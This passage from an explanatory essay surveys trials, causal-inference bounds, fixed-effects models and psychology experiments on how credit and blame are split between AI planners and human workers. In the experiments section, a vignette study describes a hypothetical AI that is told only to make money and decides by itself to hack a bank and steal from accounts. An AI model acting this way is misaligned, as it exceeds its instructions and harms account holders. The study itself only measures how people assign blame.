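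In the other half of the trial, a judge who saw the score imposed bail against its recommendation in only 70 cases, so fewer outcomes are missing. Because the two groups of cases are alike on average, the outcomes observed in this half help to fill the gap in the first and narrow the range to 15 points at most.

That was enough to show clearly that the score alone would impose unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. Whether the judge is better overall depends on how bad each mistake is. Ben-Michael and colleagues found clear support for the judge only if an unnecessary bail order counts at least 1.78 times as much as a missed crime. Below that, either could be better. They ran the same test on Llama 3, an older language model, and it would also have imposed unnecessary bail more often than the judge.

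They also calculated when the judge should see the score. The best simple rule was to show it only for people with fairly high scores and a warning about violence, but this would lower the error rate by only about one point. All these results come from about 40% of the trial's cases. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) have since reported to the county on the whole trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Small effects seem typical of the field. In *Man and machine*, Dyevre (2026) concludes from a review of the evidence that such tools have changed judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all.

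### Overrides in Kenyan clinics

A 2025 medical trial recorded how closely people followed an AI's advice. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without an AI assistant. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, which is far behind current models. It read the officer's notes as they were typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the officer could ignore.

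Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. But the officers in the two groups weren't spread evenly across the clinics. At one clinic, officers in the AI group saw 1,088 patients and those in the other group saw 401, while at another they saw 90 and 585. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

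This is an intention-to-treat result because it includes patients whose officers ignored the advice. The trial also has a "per-protocol" analysis, which often means counting only people who followed the treatment. This one deals with patients who saw officers from both groups, not with rejected advice, so it doesn't estimate the effect of following the AI.

A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their choices unjustified in 71.6% of cases. At most 232 of these 716 cases were outright rejections, so in at least 484 the officer had followed some or all of the advice. The ratings measure how reasonable the choices looked to other physicians, not whether they harmed patients.

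Dividing the trial's main result by the share of advice that officers followed would give an answer that depends on what counts as following. The answer would be four times as large if only the 19.5% counted as it would be if partial following counted too. The calculation also relies on a doubtful assumption, the exclusion restriction, that the AI affected patients only through advice that officers followed. Officers with the AI wrote better notes, and taking more care over the notes might have helped patients even when an officer rejected the advice.

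### Whether the plan made the difference this time

These effects are all averages. For a single success, the usual measure is the *probability of necessity*, the chance that the machine would have failed under the standard plan, given that it ran under the AI plan. Tian and Pearl (2013) worked out how much a trial can reveal about this probability in *Probabilities of Causation*.

For typical technicians, the probability could be anywhere from 17% to 83%. The same counting gives a range for this technician, who succeeds on 80 of 100 jobs with the AI plan. The standard plan would fail on 45 of the same 100. So the AI plan can have made the difference on at most 45 jobs. It must have made the difference on at least 25, because the standard plan would fix only 55 of the 80. Dividing by the 80 successes gives

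$$\frac{0.80-0.55}{0.80} \approx 0.31 \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \frac{0.45}{0.80} \approx 0.56.$$

In general, if $p$ is the success rate with the AI plan and $q$ the rate with the standard plan, the bounds under random assignment are

$$\frac{\max(0,\,p-q)}{p} \le PN \le \frac{\min(p,\,1-q)}{p}.$$

Tian and Pearl show that these bounds are the narrowest possible without further assumptions. The answer is 0.31 only if the AI plan never fails on a job the standard plan would have fixed, which is the noise monotonicity assumption applied to repairs. It is 0.56 if all 20 of the AI plan's failures are jobs the standard plan would have fixed. If luck under the two plans is independent, the answer is 0.45. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the method to graded outcomes, such as a machine that runs but overheats.

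Lawyers have used a similar calculation. Many civil cases depend on whether something more likely than not caused the harm, and according to Tian and Pearl, courts have often required that it at least double the risk. Doubling guarantees a probability of necessity of at least 0.5. The AI plan raises this technician's success rate by a factor of 1.45, and its probability of necessity could be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.56. A court that applied the "more likely than not" standard to credit therefore couldn't decide whether the plan deserved it.

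Like difference rewards, probabilities of necessity can add up to more than the total credit. If the alternative to the technician is an empty workshop, the technician's probability is 1 and the planner's is 0.31 to 0.56, for a sum of 1.31 to 1.56.

### What the executor's choices reveal

Records of which plan people choose can narrow the range, even though those choices make a simple comparison misleading. Suppose this technician can choose either plan outside the trial. Over 100 similar jobs, they choose the AI plan for 50 and fix 45 machines, and choose the standard plan for the other 50 and fix 40.

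The firm knows from the trial that the standard plan would fix about 55 of the 100 jobs. It fixed 40 of the 50 jobs for which the technician chose it, so it would have fixed only 15 of the other 50, for which the technician chose the AI plan. The AI plan fixed 45 of those 50 jobs, so it made the difference on at least 30. It made the difference on at most 35, because the standard plan would have failed on only 35. When this technician chooses the AI plan and the machine runs, the probability of necessity is between 30 in 45 (67%) and 35 in 45 (78%).

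The trial alone gave a range of 31% to 56%. The new range is higher because it applies to jobs on which technicians *chose* the AI plan, and they seem to choose it when the standard plan would fail. For jobs on which the firm assigns the AI plan at random, the records narrow the range only a little, to between 38% and 56%.

The records also show that the AI plan sometimes does harm. In the trial it fixes 80 of 100 machines, so it would have fixed only 35 of the 50 for which the technician chose the standard plan. The standard plan fixed 40 of those 50, so at least five of the machines it fixed would have stayed broken under the AI plan.

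Mueller, Li and Pearl (2021) show in *Causes of Effects* that such records could change who gets a scarce treatment. In their invented example, a vaccine raises survival from 37% to 57% among older people and from 45% to 55% among younger people, so older people seem to benefit more. But the vaccine could save anywhere from 20% to 57% of the older group and 10% to 55% of the younger. Data on who chooses to get vaccinated could narrow these ranges to 20%–40% for older people and 40%–55% for younger people, which would give younger people priority.

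Facts about each case can also help. In another of their examples, 68% of patients who chose a drug recovered, compared with 54% of those who didn't, and the manufacturer wanted credit for the recoveries. But men recovered more often than women with or without the drug, and were also more likely to take it. Within each sex, patients who took the drug recovered less often than those who didn't. If sex is the only thing that affects both the choice and the recovery, the drug was responsible for the recovery of at most about 1% of patients.

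The answer still depends on which group a case belongs to. Mueller and colleagues describe a treatment that would save between 10% and 50% of a population. The range is 55% to 75% for people of one ancestry and 0% to 25% for everyone else. Similarly, the credit for one repair could change greatly once someone records that the machine smelled of burnt insulation.

The main criticism of these methods is that they depend on a claim nobody can check about what would have happened in a particular case. In an invented lawsuit, Tian and Pearl have a drug manufacturer call such claims "purely metaphysical". The objection has some force, because no experiment could confirm that a given machine would have failed under the standard plan, and if the outcome would have depended on pure chance, there may be no fact to confirm. But the trial bounds allow for chance, as the figure of 0.45 for independent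 luck shows. Firms and courts also have to judge single cases somehow, and with a range they can at least see how much the data leave uncertain.

The manufacturer also objects that the records are biased because patients choose the drug for their own reasons. The method allows for that, but it requires the trial and the records to describe the same population, and small mismatches can greatly change the result. In the lawsuit, the death rate in the drug trial is 1.6% with the drug and 1.4% without it. If the drug never prevents a death, these rates alone suggest a 12.5% probability that it caused a given user's death. Adding the records raises the probability to 100%. But if the death rate without the drug were 1.5%, the combined data would be consistent with any probability from 0% to 100%.

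Tian and Pearl acknowledge that their method assumes people respond in the same way throughout. They consider this reasonable for physical devices and for patients' susceptibility to a drug, but less so in economic life, where circumstances keep changing. A repair involves both a device and a person, and people learn, so a technician may respond differently today than last year's records show.

For the technician's own decisions, the firm usually has only records. Tian and Pearl show that records alone are consistent with any probability of necessity from 0% to 100%, where the probability of necessity is the chance that a successful override made the difference. The firm could narrow this range with a trial that bans overrides on random jobs. In the repair example, it would find that the AI plan fixes only 4 of the 20 machines that smell of burnt insulation, whereas the technician fixes 10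 by overriding it. The probability of necessity would then be between 60% and 100%. However, the firm would have to order technicians to ignore the burning smell on the jobs where overrides are banned.

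## Estimates from records of who worked with whom

Few firms will run a trial that bans overrides, but many keep records of which planner and executor handled each job. If planners and executors change partners often enough, an analyst can use those records to estimate how much each one usually adds, without re-running any job.

The usual model is the earlier formula for a research project's score, with planner $p$ in place of the idea and executor $e$ in place of the researcher:

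$$Y_{pek} = \mu + a_p + b_e + c_{pe} + \varepsilon_{pek}.$$

As before, $c_{pe}$ is the interaction and $\varepsilon_{pek}$ is luck. The subscript $k$ numbers the jobs that the same pair does together.

### Two planners and two technicians

Suppose a firm scores each repair from 0 to 100. Ana has only used planner A, and her repairs average 80. Raj has only used planner B, and his average 56. Planner A may be 24 points better than planner B, Ana may be 24 points better than Raj, or the gap may combine both differences. More repairs by the same two pairs would not show which explanation is correct.

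Now Ana does some similar jobs with planner B and averages 70. Since the person is the same, planner A seems to add 10 points more than planner B. With planner B, Ana averages 14 points more than Raj. If there is no interaction, Raj should therefore average $56 + 10 = 66$ with planner A.

At least one technician has to switch planners for this to work. Even then, the records give only differences, because adding 5 to both planners' effects and subtracting 5 from both technicians' would leave every predicted score the same. So the firm can learn that planner A adds 10 points more than planner B, but not how many of Ana's 80 points come from planner A.

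To check for an interaction, the firm needs to see Raj work with planner A. Suppose he averages 60 instead of 66.

| | Ana | Raj |
|---|---|---|
| Planner A | 80 | 60 |
| Planner B | 70 | 56 |

Planner A is worth 10 points to Ana and 4 to Raj, so the interaction is 6. If each pair had done only one job, those 6 points could just as well be luck. Repeated jobs by the same pair separate the two, because the interaction stays the same from job to job and luck doesn't. If one pair's scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and each pair does $n$ jobs, the standard error of the interaction is

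$$\sqrt{4 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{n}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With $\sigma = 3$, four jobs per pair reduce the standard error to 3 points, just enough to detect an interaction of 6. With $\sigma = 15$, the firm would need 100 jobs per pair for the same precision.

### Workers, firms and basketball players

Economists have used this method for decades to study why some firms pay more than others. A high-paying firm may pay everyone well, or it may employ people who would earn a lot anywhere. *High Wage Workers and High Wage Firms* (Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis, 1999) separated the two explanations using data on over a million French workers and more than 500,000 firms. It found that differences between people were a very important source of wage variation and differences between firms mattered less.

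People who change jobs make it possible to compare firms in this model, as Ana did for the repair firm. *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects* (Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa, 2026) explains that a chain of job moves is enough to connect two firms, even if they have never shared a worker. If some workers moved between firms 1 and 3 and others between firms 2 and 3, an analyst can compare firms 1 and 2 through firm 3. Firms linked in this way form a *connected set*, and the analyst has to leave out any firm outside it.

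When only a few workers have moved between firms, the estimates are noisy, and the noise makes firms look more different than they are. It also hides any tendency for high-wage workers to work at high-wage firms. In data from five countries that Bonhomme and colleagues discuss, firms seemed to account for 12% to 24% of wage variation before a correction for this bias and 5% to 17% after it. *High Wage Workers Work for High Wage Firms* (Borovičková and Shimer, 2019) reports a correlation of 0.4 to 0.6 between worker and firm types in Austrian data, where the standard estimator suggested none. A company with hundreds of technicians could likewise overestimate the differences between its planners if only three technicians had ever switched planners.

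The standard model also leaves out interactions. Bonhomme and colleagues report that an additive model of log wages fits Swedish data reasonably well, but they also find evidence of interactions and of lasting effects from past employers. Another limitation is that the model estimates effects on wages, which aren't the same as output. A firm may pay more because it shares its profits or because the work is unpleasant, so its effect on wages isn't its credit for what its workers produce.

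Basketball analysts apply the idea to output. A player's *plus-minus* is the points their team scores minus the points it concedes while they are on the court. This overrates a weak player who shares the court with a star. *Adjusted plus-minus* models the score margin in each stretch of play as the sum of the five home players' effects, minus the sum of the five visitors' effects, plus luck. Coaches substitute often, so most players appear in many combinations. But if two teammates always play together, the data show only their combined effect. If they nearly always do, the separate estimates are very noisy, and analysts often pull the estimates toward zero to reduce this noise. The basic version has no interactions between players, so a passer who is valuable only alongside good shooters gets an estimate averaged over whichever teammates the coach chose.

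### Managers with randomly assigned teams

Coaches and employers don't choose partners at random. In *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?*, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025) report a laboratory experiment in which they randomly assigned 555 people to work together. They formed 728 teams of one manager and two workers, and nearly every manager led four different teams. The teams solved numerical, spatial and analytical problems, and a team's score was its lowest score on the three types. Managers assigned tasks, monitored progress and also solved problems, so their role was broader than that of a planner who only writes plans.

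Everyone had taken individual tests on similar problems beforehand. Weidmann and colleagues used the results to predict each team's score, then checked whether some managers' teams consistently beat the prediction. A manager one standard deviation better than average raised a team's score by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for the same increase in the workers' own problem-solving skill. Managers' results with three of their teams also predicted how the remaining team would do. In the half of the experiment where a lottery chose the managers, the estimated effect was 0.18, but with so much less data the researchers couldn't reliably distinguish it from zero.

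The experiment provides stronger evidence that managers matter than evidence about which managers are good. An effect of 0.22 standard deviations accounts for only about 5% of the variation in team scores. By a rough calculation from the published figures, about a fifth of the variation in managers' four-team averages reflects real differences between managers, and the rest reflects luck or the mix of workers. Raising that share to 80% would take about 70 teams per manager. Since managers didn't lead the same team twice, the experiment also can't separate a good match between manager and team from a lucky session.

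Weidmann and colleagues then applied a similar method to records from a South American grocery chain whose managers moved between stores. They estimated that a manager who was one standard deviation better raised a store's annual sales by about 25%. That figure is much more impressive, but the chain didn't assign managers to stores at random.

### Ability alone and ability with an AI

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, used a related model to ask whether people who solve problems well alone also do best with an AI. They analyzed data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in math, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with a randomly chosen chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

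The model gives each person $i$ one ability for working alone, $\theta_i$, and another for working with the AI, $\kappa_i$. Question $j$ has a difficulty $\beta_j$, which changes by $\gamma_j$ when the AI is available:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})} = \begin{cases} \theta_i - \beta_j & \text{alone} \\ \kappa_i - (\beta_j + \gamma_j) & \text{with the AI.} \end{cases}$$

People alone got 55.5% of questions right, GPT-4o alone got 71% and Llama alone got 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama raised it by 16. (Riedl and Weidmann's 2025 version gave 29 and 23 points.) The 32-point gap between the two chatbots shrank to about 6 points when people used them. Both models are old, but the result is a reason to be cautious about choosing a planner by how well it does on its own.

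The two-ability model predicted answers clearly better than a model with a single ability per person. The correlation between solo ability and ability with the AI was 0.34 in the main analysis and 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone, whose solo ability could be estimated more precisely. Even at 0.64, solo ability accounts for only about 41% of the variation in ability with the AI. A firm that gave its AI plans to whoever worked best alone would therefore often choose the wrong people.

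Random assignment lets Riedl and Weidmann compare the two chatbots on average. But each person used only one, so the data can't show whether some people work especially well with GPT-4o and others with Llama. They also tested for other interactions and found no sign that some people benefited more from the AI on hard questions than their general ability would predict. Skill at working with the AI did help slightly more on questions that the AI tended to get right.

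Whether an interaction appears also depends on the scale. The model adds effects in log-odds, so the same boost can take one person from 50% to 73% and another from 88% to 95%. In percentage points, the first person gains more than three times as much. A firm that counts running machines would therefore see an interaction that doesn't appear in log-odds.

Chatting with an AI also differs from receiving a finished plan. Riedl and Weidmann therefore analyzed a second data set, in which 1,621 people either worked alone or saw an AI's recommendation and explanation but couldn't ask it anything. People who saw the recommendation did worse than those working alone on every question the AI got wrong, and their gains came almost entirely from following it when it was right. They also differed a lot in how readily they followed it.

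Differences like these make an executor's effect depend on the planner. Suppose one technician follows every plan, while another ignores plans and fixes 75% of machines. The follower does 15 points better than the other technician with a planner that is right 90% of the time, but 15 points worse with one that is right 60% of the time. An analyst with records from only one of these planners would rank the two technicians confidently, but the ranking might be wrong for the next planner.

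### When the pairing isn't random

The model allows the best technicians to work with the best planners, but its estimates are biased if the pairing depends on something in the luck term, such as how hard an individual job is. Economists call the assumption that pairing doesn't depend on the luck term *exogenous mobility*.

Managers have good reasons to violate this assumption. In Peru's environmental enforcement agency, managers normally decide which legal analyst handles which case. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, report an experiment with 95 analysts and 1,405 cases, in which a random subset of the analysts got their cases from an algorithm and the rest from managers. The algorithm lowered the share of cases finished on time by about 5 percentage points, from roughly 40%. Ferreira and Cermeño León attribute the drop to managers giving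 complex cases to experienced analysts, which the algorithm did not do. The algorithm also evened out workloads, which may have contributed.

Matching of this kind can make the better worker look worse, as in this invented example:

| | Success on easy faults | Success on hard faults | Jobs | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 60% | 20 easy, 80 hard | 66% |
| Raj | 80% | 40% | 80 easy, 20 hard | 72% |

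A researcher could correct for this if the records showed which faults were hard. But the Peruvian managers probably also knew things about cases and analysts that weren't in any database, and that knowledge was part of what made them useful. Pairing people and cases at random would therefore give the firm better records for estimating credit, but might leave more machines broken.

Luck can also affect who switches. A technician who switches from planner A to planner B after a run of bad luck will probably do better on the next few jobs with any planner, so the records will make planner B look better than it is.

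Executors also learn, so $b_e$ changes over time. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) points out that when people and AI are good at different kinds of cases, people need to learn when to rely on the AI and when to rely on themselves. If every technician used planner A last year and planner B this year, planner B will get credit for whatever the technicians learned in between.

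Updates to AI models cause the same problem, because "planner A" may be a different program from one month to the next. Suppose that the vendor moves everyone to a new version on the same day. For the same technicians on similar jobs, the expected change in score is

$$(a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}}) + (\text{change in the technicians' skill}).$$

The records show only the sum of the two. The firm could separate them by keeping the old version for a random share of jobs and treating each version as a separate planner, but it would have to start collecting data again with every update. At two jobs a day, each technician would need about five months to complete 100 jobs with each version, and by then the vendor may well have replaced the model again.

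### Packers who choose a bigger box

Records of overrides have the same selection problem that burnt insulation caused in the repair example, but they can still help a firm improve its plans. In Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm tells workers which items to pack in which box and in what order. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers departed from these instructions on 5.8% of packages, and that the departures increased packing time.

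Sun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of departure. In an *information deviation*, the worker has information the algorithm lacks and a better solution. In a *complexity deviation*, the worker can't or won't carry out the instruction exactly, perhaps because the items fit only if arranged very carefully. Both could appear in the records as "used a larger box". The worker may deserve credit for an information deviation, but a complexity deviation may partly reflect a flaw in the plan.

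They then built a version of the algorithm that predicts when workers are likely to switch to a larger box and changes the instruction for those packages in advance. In a trial that randomly assigned orders to the new or the old algorithm, workers switched boxes on 23.8% of the targeted packages with the new version and 29.5% with the old one. Average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5%.

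That 4.5% is the new planner's average credit, measured against the old planner as the default. The trial also shows why an employer shouldn't simply blame workers for departures, since changing only the plans cut the rate of switching by about a fifth.

### Tracing who proposed what

When people plan with an AI in conversation, the firm may have a log of everything both of them wrote. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, introduce COTRACE, a system that uses language models to divide contributions from such logs. It works in four steps:

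1. Split each message into small actions and label each one as shaping the goal, carrying it out or neither.
2. Extract the *requirements*, which are conditions that the result must meet and that a reader could check with a yes or no.
3. Rate how strongly each action influenced each requirement, with up to 3 points for an indirect influence and up to 5 for a direct one.
4. Add up the points for each speaker and role.

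Suppose an AI mentions that a certain type of belt wears out early, and a technician then says the plan must include a belt inspection. If COTRACE gives the AI's remark 2 points and the technician's request 5, the technician gets 71% of the credit for shaping this requirement and the AI gets 29%.

Kim and colleagues applied COTRACE to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The AI's share was 11% to 26% for shaping the goals, depending on the task, and 96% to 99% for carrying them out. It rarely set the overall goal and contributed more to detailed requirements. In a study of ten people, participants rated their own contribution to carrying out the goals 1.8 points lower on a five-point scale after seeing COTRACE's analysis of their conversations. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that simply seeing the numbers may have swayed these ratings.

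One of the researchers checked samples of the extracted goals, requirements and influences and judged more than 90% of them correct. The main findings held when the team deliberately added errors to up to 30% of the labels. But the results can depend heavily on the choice of language model. GPT-5.2, the main judge, traced 37% of requirements to the AI's messages, while Llama-3.1-8B traced 77% to them and extracted about 2.7 times as many requirements. Larger models gave results much closer to GPT-5.2's.

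Some contributions leave little trace in a log. One participant, who had asked the AI for options and picked among them, objected that COTRACE missed "the cognitive work of choosing between the items". A technician who checks a plan, finds it sound and follows it would have the same complaint. People can also change the split by saying less. In simulated conversations, the AI's share of new requirements rose from 31% to 70% when the simulated user gave only vague hints about what they wanted.

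More basically, COTRACE measures where a requirement came from, not what difference it made. Suppose the AI proposes nine rules about how to write up a repair, and the technician insists on replacing a cracked sensor. If each requirement is worth the same number of points, the AI gets 90% of the credit, although the machine would run just as well without its rules. Points are never negative, so a requirement that ruins the repair gets as much credit as one that saves it. And if the AI mentions the sensor first, it may get credit for something the technician was about to suggest.

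Kim and colleagues describe the scores as estimates of contribution, not measures of quality or responsibility. Their simulations support this caution, since the number of requirements a session produced had almost no correlation with the quality of the result (−0.002). To measure a suggestion's value, a firm could use the logs to pick one that the AI often makes, such as the belt inspection, and remove it from a randomly chosen half of the plans. The difference in success rates would be the suggestion's average credit, and it would be close to zero if technicians inspected the belt anyway.

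## Experiments on how people assign credit and blame

When a firm has neither a trial nor useful records, a supervisor, a customer or a jury usually decides who deserves the credit. An explicit formula gave the clinician 73.5% of the blame in the sepsis simulator, but people rarely use one. Psychologists have run experiments to find out what sways people's decisions. The experiments measure how people do divide credit and blame, which may differ from how they should. Besides who made a difference, people may consider factors such as who meant harm, who could have foreseen it and who was free to refuse.

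### Swapping the human and the AI

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado told online participants in the UK and the US about a theft from bank accounts. In one version, a man tells an AI to make money by breaking into accounts at a particular bank, and the AI does so. In another, he tells it only to make money, and the AI decides to hack the bank. Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the man carried it out.

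Roughly 55 people read each original version and 80 read each swapped one. They rated each party's causal role and blame from 0 to 100. The ratings were separate, so they didn't have to add up to 100.

| Roles | Instruction | Causal role, human | Causal role, AI | Blame, human | Blame, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human instructs, AI acts | Make money by hacking the bank | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
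| Human instructs, AI acts | Make money | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI instructs, human acts | Make money by hacking the bank | 83 | 57 | 87 | 57 |
| AI instructs, human acts | Make money | 92 | 25 | 94 | 25 |

When the instruction named the crime, participants blamed the human more than the AI, whichever role the human had. When it didn't, they blamed whoever had decided to hack the bank, but they blamed a human who made that decision more than an AI that did (94 versus 74).

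Participants also estimated how likely the theft would have been without each party. When the AI told Brown to hack the bank, the average estimate was about 30 out of 100 for each. A difference reward based on these estimates would treat the AI and Brown almost equally, yet the same participants gave Brown 30 points more blame than the AI.

Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI that obeys an order as a tool, but see a man who obeys an AI as someone who could have refused. They didn't measure perceived control directly, so this explanation is a guess. The comparison between the original and swapped versions is also imperfect, because they recruited the two groups separately and the second group was about seven years older on average.

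The AI's "plan" was a single sentence, and Brown found the bank's security flaws himself. A technician who follows detailed repair steps does much less of the thinking than Brown did and might get less of the blame. The experiment also covers only one crime, and participants did not rate praise.

### Adding more parties to the story

In a later experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer. In the version where the user asks only for money, the developer had failed to do proper security tests. Participants gave the developer 82 for both causal role and blame, compared with 73 and 68 for the AI. The user's ratings fell to 38 and 36, from 51 and 50 in the story without a developer, even though the new story added that the user had left the AI unsupervised to go grocery shopping. The AI's ratings didn't change significantly.

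Another experiment split the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a software tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants gave the tool 79 points of blame and the language model 70, and the user's blame fell to 28. A user who made the same request therefore got 50, 36 or 28 points, depending on which other parties the story described.

Shapley values also change when an analyst adds a player, but the analyst has to list the players. A supervisor rating a technician may not notice that the rating depends on whether anyone mentioned the planner's developer.

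### What might have happened, and who was driving

*Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration* (Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, 2024) tested whether people reason about counterfactuals when they assign responsibility. Fifty participants watched 16 simulated commutes in which a person and an AI shared the driving and arrived too late. The person knew about road closures and the AI knew about traffic jams. At some point the AI asked who should drive the rest of the way, and the person decided.

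The model predicts the person's responsibility, $r_H$, from two quantities. One is $e$, the probability that the person would have made the other choice, given what they knew. The other is $c$, the probability that the other choice would have got them to work on time:

$$r_H = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 e + \alpha_3 c + \alpha_4\, e c.$$

The researchers estimated the weights $\alpha$ from the ratings. The last term lets a missed chance count for more if the person should have seen it.

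The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with the average ratings of the person in each commute, compared with 0.38 for a simpler rule based only on driving time. For the AI, the simpler rule did better, with a correlation of 0.96 compared with 0.64 for a counterfactual model, although ratings of the AI didn't vary much. Overall, participants held the person more responsible than the AI.

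Some commutes came in pairs that differed only in whether the person's other choice would have worked. A difference reward would give the person all the blame in one case and none in the other, but participants' ratings differed by only 6.5 points out of 100 between the two cases (95% interval −0.8 to 13.8). Participants also varied a lot. The time-at-the-wheel rule best described how 21 of the 50 participants rated the person, while the full model best described three.

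An AI that plans repairs leaves the work itself to human workers. If people judge an AI mainly by how much of the work it visibly does, they may give it too little credit for a good plan and too little blame for a bad one.

### Does the nearest human take the blame?

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that human operators often take the blame for failures of automated systems they barely control. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

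One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Elish accepts that this made the accident worse, but managers had ignored earlier trouble with clogged filters, and the control room's design misled the operators. Newspapers worked from press releases by the plant's management and public officials, and mostly reported the accident as human error.

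Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, but *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out that the automated system had also failed to identify the victim.

These cases show that operators can take blame that belongs partly to others, but not how often they do. Some experiments support Elish. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked roughly 1,800 people to consider a two-member team that had mishandled bank loans, for example by discriminating against applicants. Participants weren't told which member was at fault. They gave the human 7 to 14 points more of the responsibility, out of 100, when the other member was an AI instead of another person.

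Participants didn't always hold the human more responsible than the AI. In the first experiment, they imagined being on the team and assigned themselves 48 points when they worked with an AI, up from 41 with a colleague. In the other experiments, the human working with an AI got between 56 and 66 points. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the shift partly to a belief that AI has less autonomy. They didn't preregister the studies, so readers can't check which analyses they had planned.

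Research on driving has produced mixed results. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) describes studies in which people blamed humans who had little or no control, including the occupants of fully automated vehicles. Carro and Lagnado cite others in which people blamed automated vehicles more than humans. In their own first experiment, 50 participants gave the AI 78 points of blame and the user 45. When Carro and Lagnado added a negligent developer, the user got the least blame of the three.

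People may readily blame a distant company once they know what it did, so the evidence may be less contradictory than it looks. Carro and Lagnado's participants read exactly what the developer had done wrong, while newspaper readers in 1979 learned mostly about the operators' mistakes.

An experiment with real money more closely resembles the case of a planner whose advice the executor can reject. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), people chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while a charity got 40. Some first read advice from a person or from GPT-4. Then 633 evaluators could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish each choice, and each point spent took three from the decision-maker.

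Evaluators punished selfish choices slightly less when the decision-maker had been advised to be selfish. They spent an average of 4.3 points on punishment in that case, compared with 5.4 when there was no advice and 6.1 when the advice was to be generous. Whether the advice came from a person or an AI made almost no difference (4.35 and 4.33 points, respectively, after selfish advice). When decision-makers followed selfish advice, evaluators assigned about 38% of the responsibility to a human adviser and 36% to an AI, leaving most of it with the decision-maker.

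### Credit for good results

People assign blame and praise differently. Guglielmo and Malle (2019), in *Asymmetric morality*, found that people distinguish more finely between thoughts, desires and intentions when they blame than when they praise. The evidence that blame is also more extreme than praise was weaker.

AI seems to add a further asymmetry. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, asked 1,802 people in four countries about Robin, who publishes a blog post after a quick skim. The post contains either useful information or harmful disinformation. When Robin had used a standard language model instead of writing the post by hand, participants gave Robin less credit for the useful post: 19 points less in the UK, 25 in the US and 12 in China. Blame for the harmful post didn't fall significantly in any of these countries, and in Britain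 it rose by 11 points. (A programming error ruined this comparison in Singapore.)

Robin lost little or no credit if the model had been trained on Robin's own earlier writing. Participants' comments suggest that they based credit on the person's own effort and ideas. By that standard, a technician who skillfully follows someone else's plan may get less credit than the result deserves.

In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, participants held an active AI driving assistant far more responsible for good outcomes than for bad ones, but held the human driver about equally responsible for both. *The Double Standard of Ownership* reports that people shifted more of the blame than of the praise for a robot's actions to the human in charge, but did not do so for an employee's actions.

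In those studies the AI or robot acted or wrote something itself, so the asymmetry may not apply to advice. Leib and colleagues found that when decision-makers in the charity experiment followed generous advice, human advisers got 37.5% of the responsibility and AI advisers got 35%, about the same as for selfish advice.

People give an AI less credit than a person for some kinds of work. He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, asked 155 employees of a large technology company to imagine writing a document with a partner. The partner was a colleague for about half of them and an AI for the rest. The employees rated the partner's authorship on a scale that included −3 (none), −2 (an acknowledgment), −1 (second author) and, at the top, 3 (sole author).

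| Partner's contribution | AI | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the whole text when asked | 1.85 | 2.47 |
| Writes half of the text | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| Adds new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |
| Makes recommendations when asked | −1.64 | −1.54 |

The AI got significantly less credit than a human partner for writing the whole text or half of it, but the gaps for ideas and recommendations could be due to chance. AI and human partners that only made recommendations both got little more than an acknowledgment, even though He and colleagues had told participants to assume that every contribution ended up in the document. An AI planner may therefore lose more credit for only giving advice than for being an AI. Participants were dividing credit between themselves and the partner, which may have made them less generous.

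### Ratings in the planner's score

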